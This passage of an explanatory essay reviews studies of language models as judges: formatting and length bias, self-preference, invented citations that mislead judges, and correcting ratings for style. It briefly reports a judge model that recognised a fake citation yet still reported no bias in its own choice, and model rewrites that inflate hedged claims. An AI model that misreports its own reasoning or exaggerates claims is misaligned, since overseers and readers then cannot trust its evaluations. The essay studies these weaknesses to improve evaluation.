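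Tsirtsis and colleagues measured opinion with software that compares a post to examples people have labelled as for or against, so some of the shift may be extra emphasis. But emphasis can also change a claim. In the paper's invented opening example, someone writes that AI "might be a useful tool" in education, and the improved post says it will "revolutionize education for every student".

None of the 13 topics was AI risk, and asking for a post to be improved invites more changes than asking for a neutral paraphrase. The result is still a good reason to have a person list the original's premises and to check a model's rewrites against that list, with particular attention to words such as "could", "some" and "likely".

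### Language models as judges

Models can also replace the panel, and AI developers already use them to grade other models' answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models as judges on pairs of answers that should have tied. In one set, the two answers had identical content, but one had headings, bullet points and similar formatting. In another, one answer was about 2.8 times as long but no better. The table shows how often each judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus how often it preferred the other. An unbiased judge would score zero.

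| Judge | Formatted answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make a text easier to use, so preferring it isn't always a mistake. But two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer only 57 per cent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. The human check was very small, though the gap is wide.

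Judges do much better when one answer is plainly wrong. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave wrong answers to factual questions a stylistic advantage, such as "It is definitively established that", and right answers a disadvantage, such as "It is possible that". The table shows how often three models still chose the right answer. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Judge | Confident wording | Formatting | Invented citations | Invented citations, after a warning |
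|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 97.6% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 91.2% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Confident wording seldom misled these models, but invented citations often did. Warning a model about citations before it judged helped more than having it review its decision afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 questions wrong. The warning corrected 62 of those answers, and the review corrected 28. In a typical failed review, the model identified the citation as fake but still found no bias in its own choice.

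Together, the two studies suggest that style sways a model most when it has little other information to judge by. This is a problem for evaluating arguments about AI catastrophe, which can't be checked against known answers. Yin and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to more subjective judgements.

Other studies differ on how serious the problem is. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that model judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the best judges generally gave biased answers lower scores than clean ones. Gao and colleagues had models score one answer at a time, and comparing answers directly may make differences in style more noticeable. A judge that marks down anything that looks like a trick is also biased, since it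 could penalise an honest writer who sounds confident.

### Do models prefer their own prose?

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones, between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, while people chose GPT-4's only 36 per cent of the time. The reanalysis found little evidence for the worry that a model favours its own text in particular. That preference was only about 2 percentage points stronger than the model's general preference for AI prose would predict, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

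The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. But the reanalysis uses the original researchers' public data and would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points. If the finding still holds, using models from different companies as judges won't remove the preference for AI prose, because they share it. Every judge could rate a model's paraphrase of an argument above the human-written original.

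Some apparent favouritism is just error. A judge that can't solve a hard problem may approve its own wrong answer because it can't detect the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge approves its own wrong answers with how often it approves equally wrong answers from a similar model.

Hiding who wrote an argument helps an evaluator judge its substance. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list. The selections carried no prose style, and the models showed no self-preference when they didn't know who had made each one. Selections scored higher when labelled as the judge's own and lower when labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting answers in a different style reduced self-preference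 but did not eliminate it.

Soumik also tested ways to make model judges more reliable. The most successful method had the model reason step by step, score five qualities separately, and repeat the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, calling it a tie if the verdict changed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human judges by 11.5 percentage points. Still, the best result for any model was 71 per cent agreement, and style can sway human judges too. Before relying on a model to rate arguments about AI, researchers should test whether it can spot planted flaws in every style they plan to use.

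### Correcting for style afterwards

An evaluator can also leave the texts alone and adjust the ratings. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how much length and formatting contributed to the votes and removed that contribution, which changed the chatbots' ranking.

It is hard to know whether such a correction removes the right amount. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studied a similar French website. In one analysis, bold text was associated with 20.4 per cent higher odds of winning when the researchers considered only formatting, but this fell to 11 per cent once they included length and language. Correcting for formatting also did not bring the ranking closer to the models' results on capability tests. If anything, the ranking moved slightly further away, though the differences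 could be due to chance.

Answers that differ in style usually also differ in substance. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to positive and negative tone. They acknowledge that a positive tone may be more common in better answers, in which case removing the effect of tone would also remove some of the credit for quality.

Length poses the same problem for arguments about AI. Explaining why an AI system would seek power takes more words than writing "instrumental convergence", so a correction for length would penalise the explanation. Researchers can avoid this by having writers give the same reasons in every version from the start, as the panel design requires.
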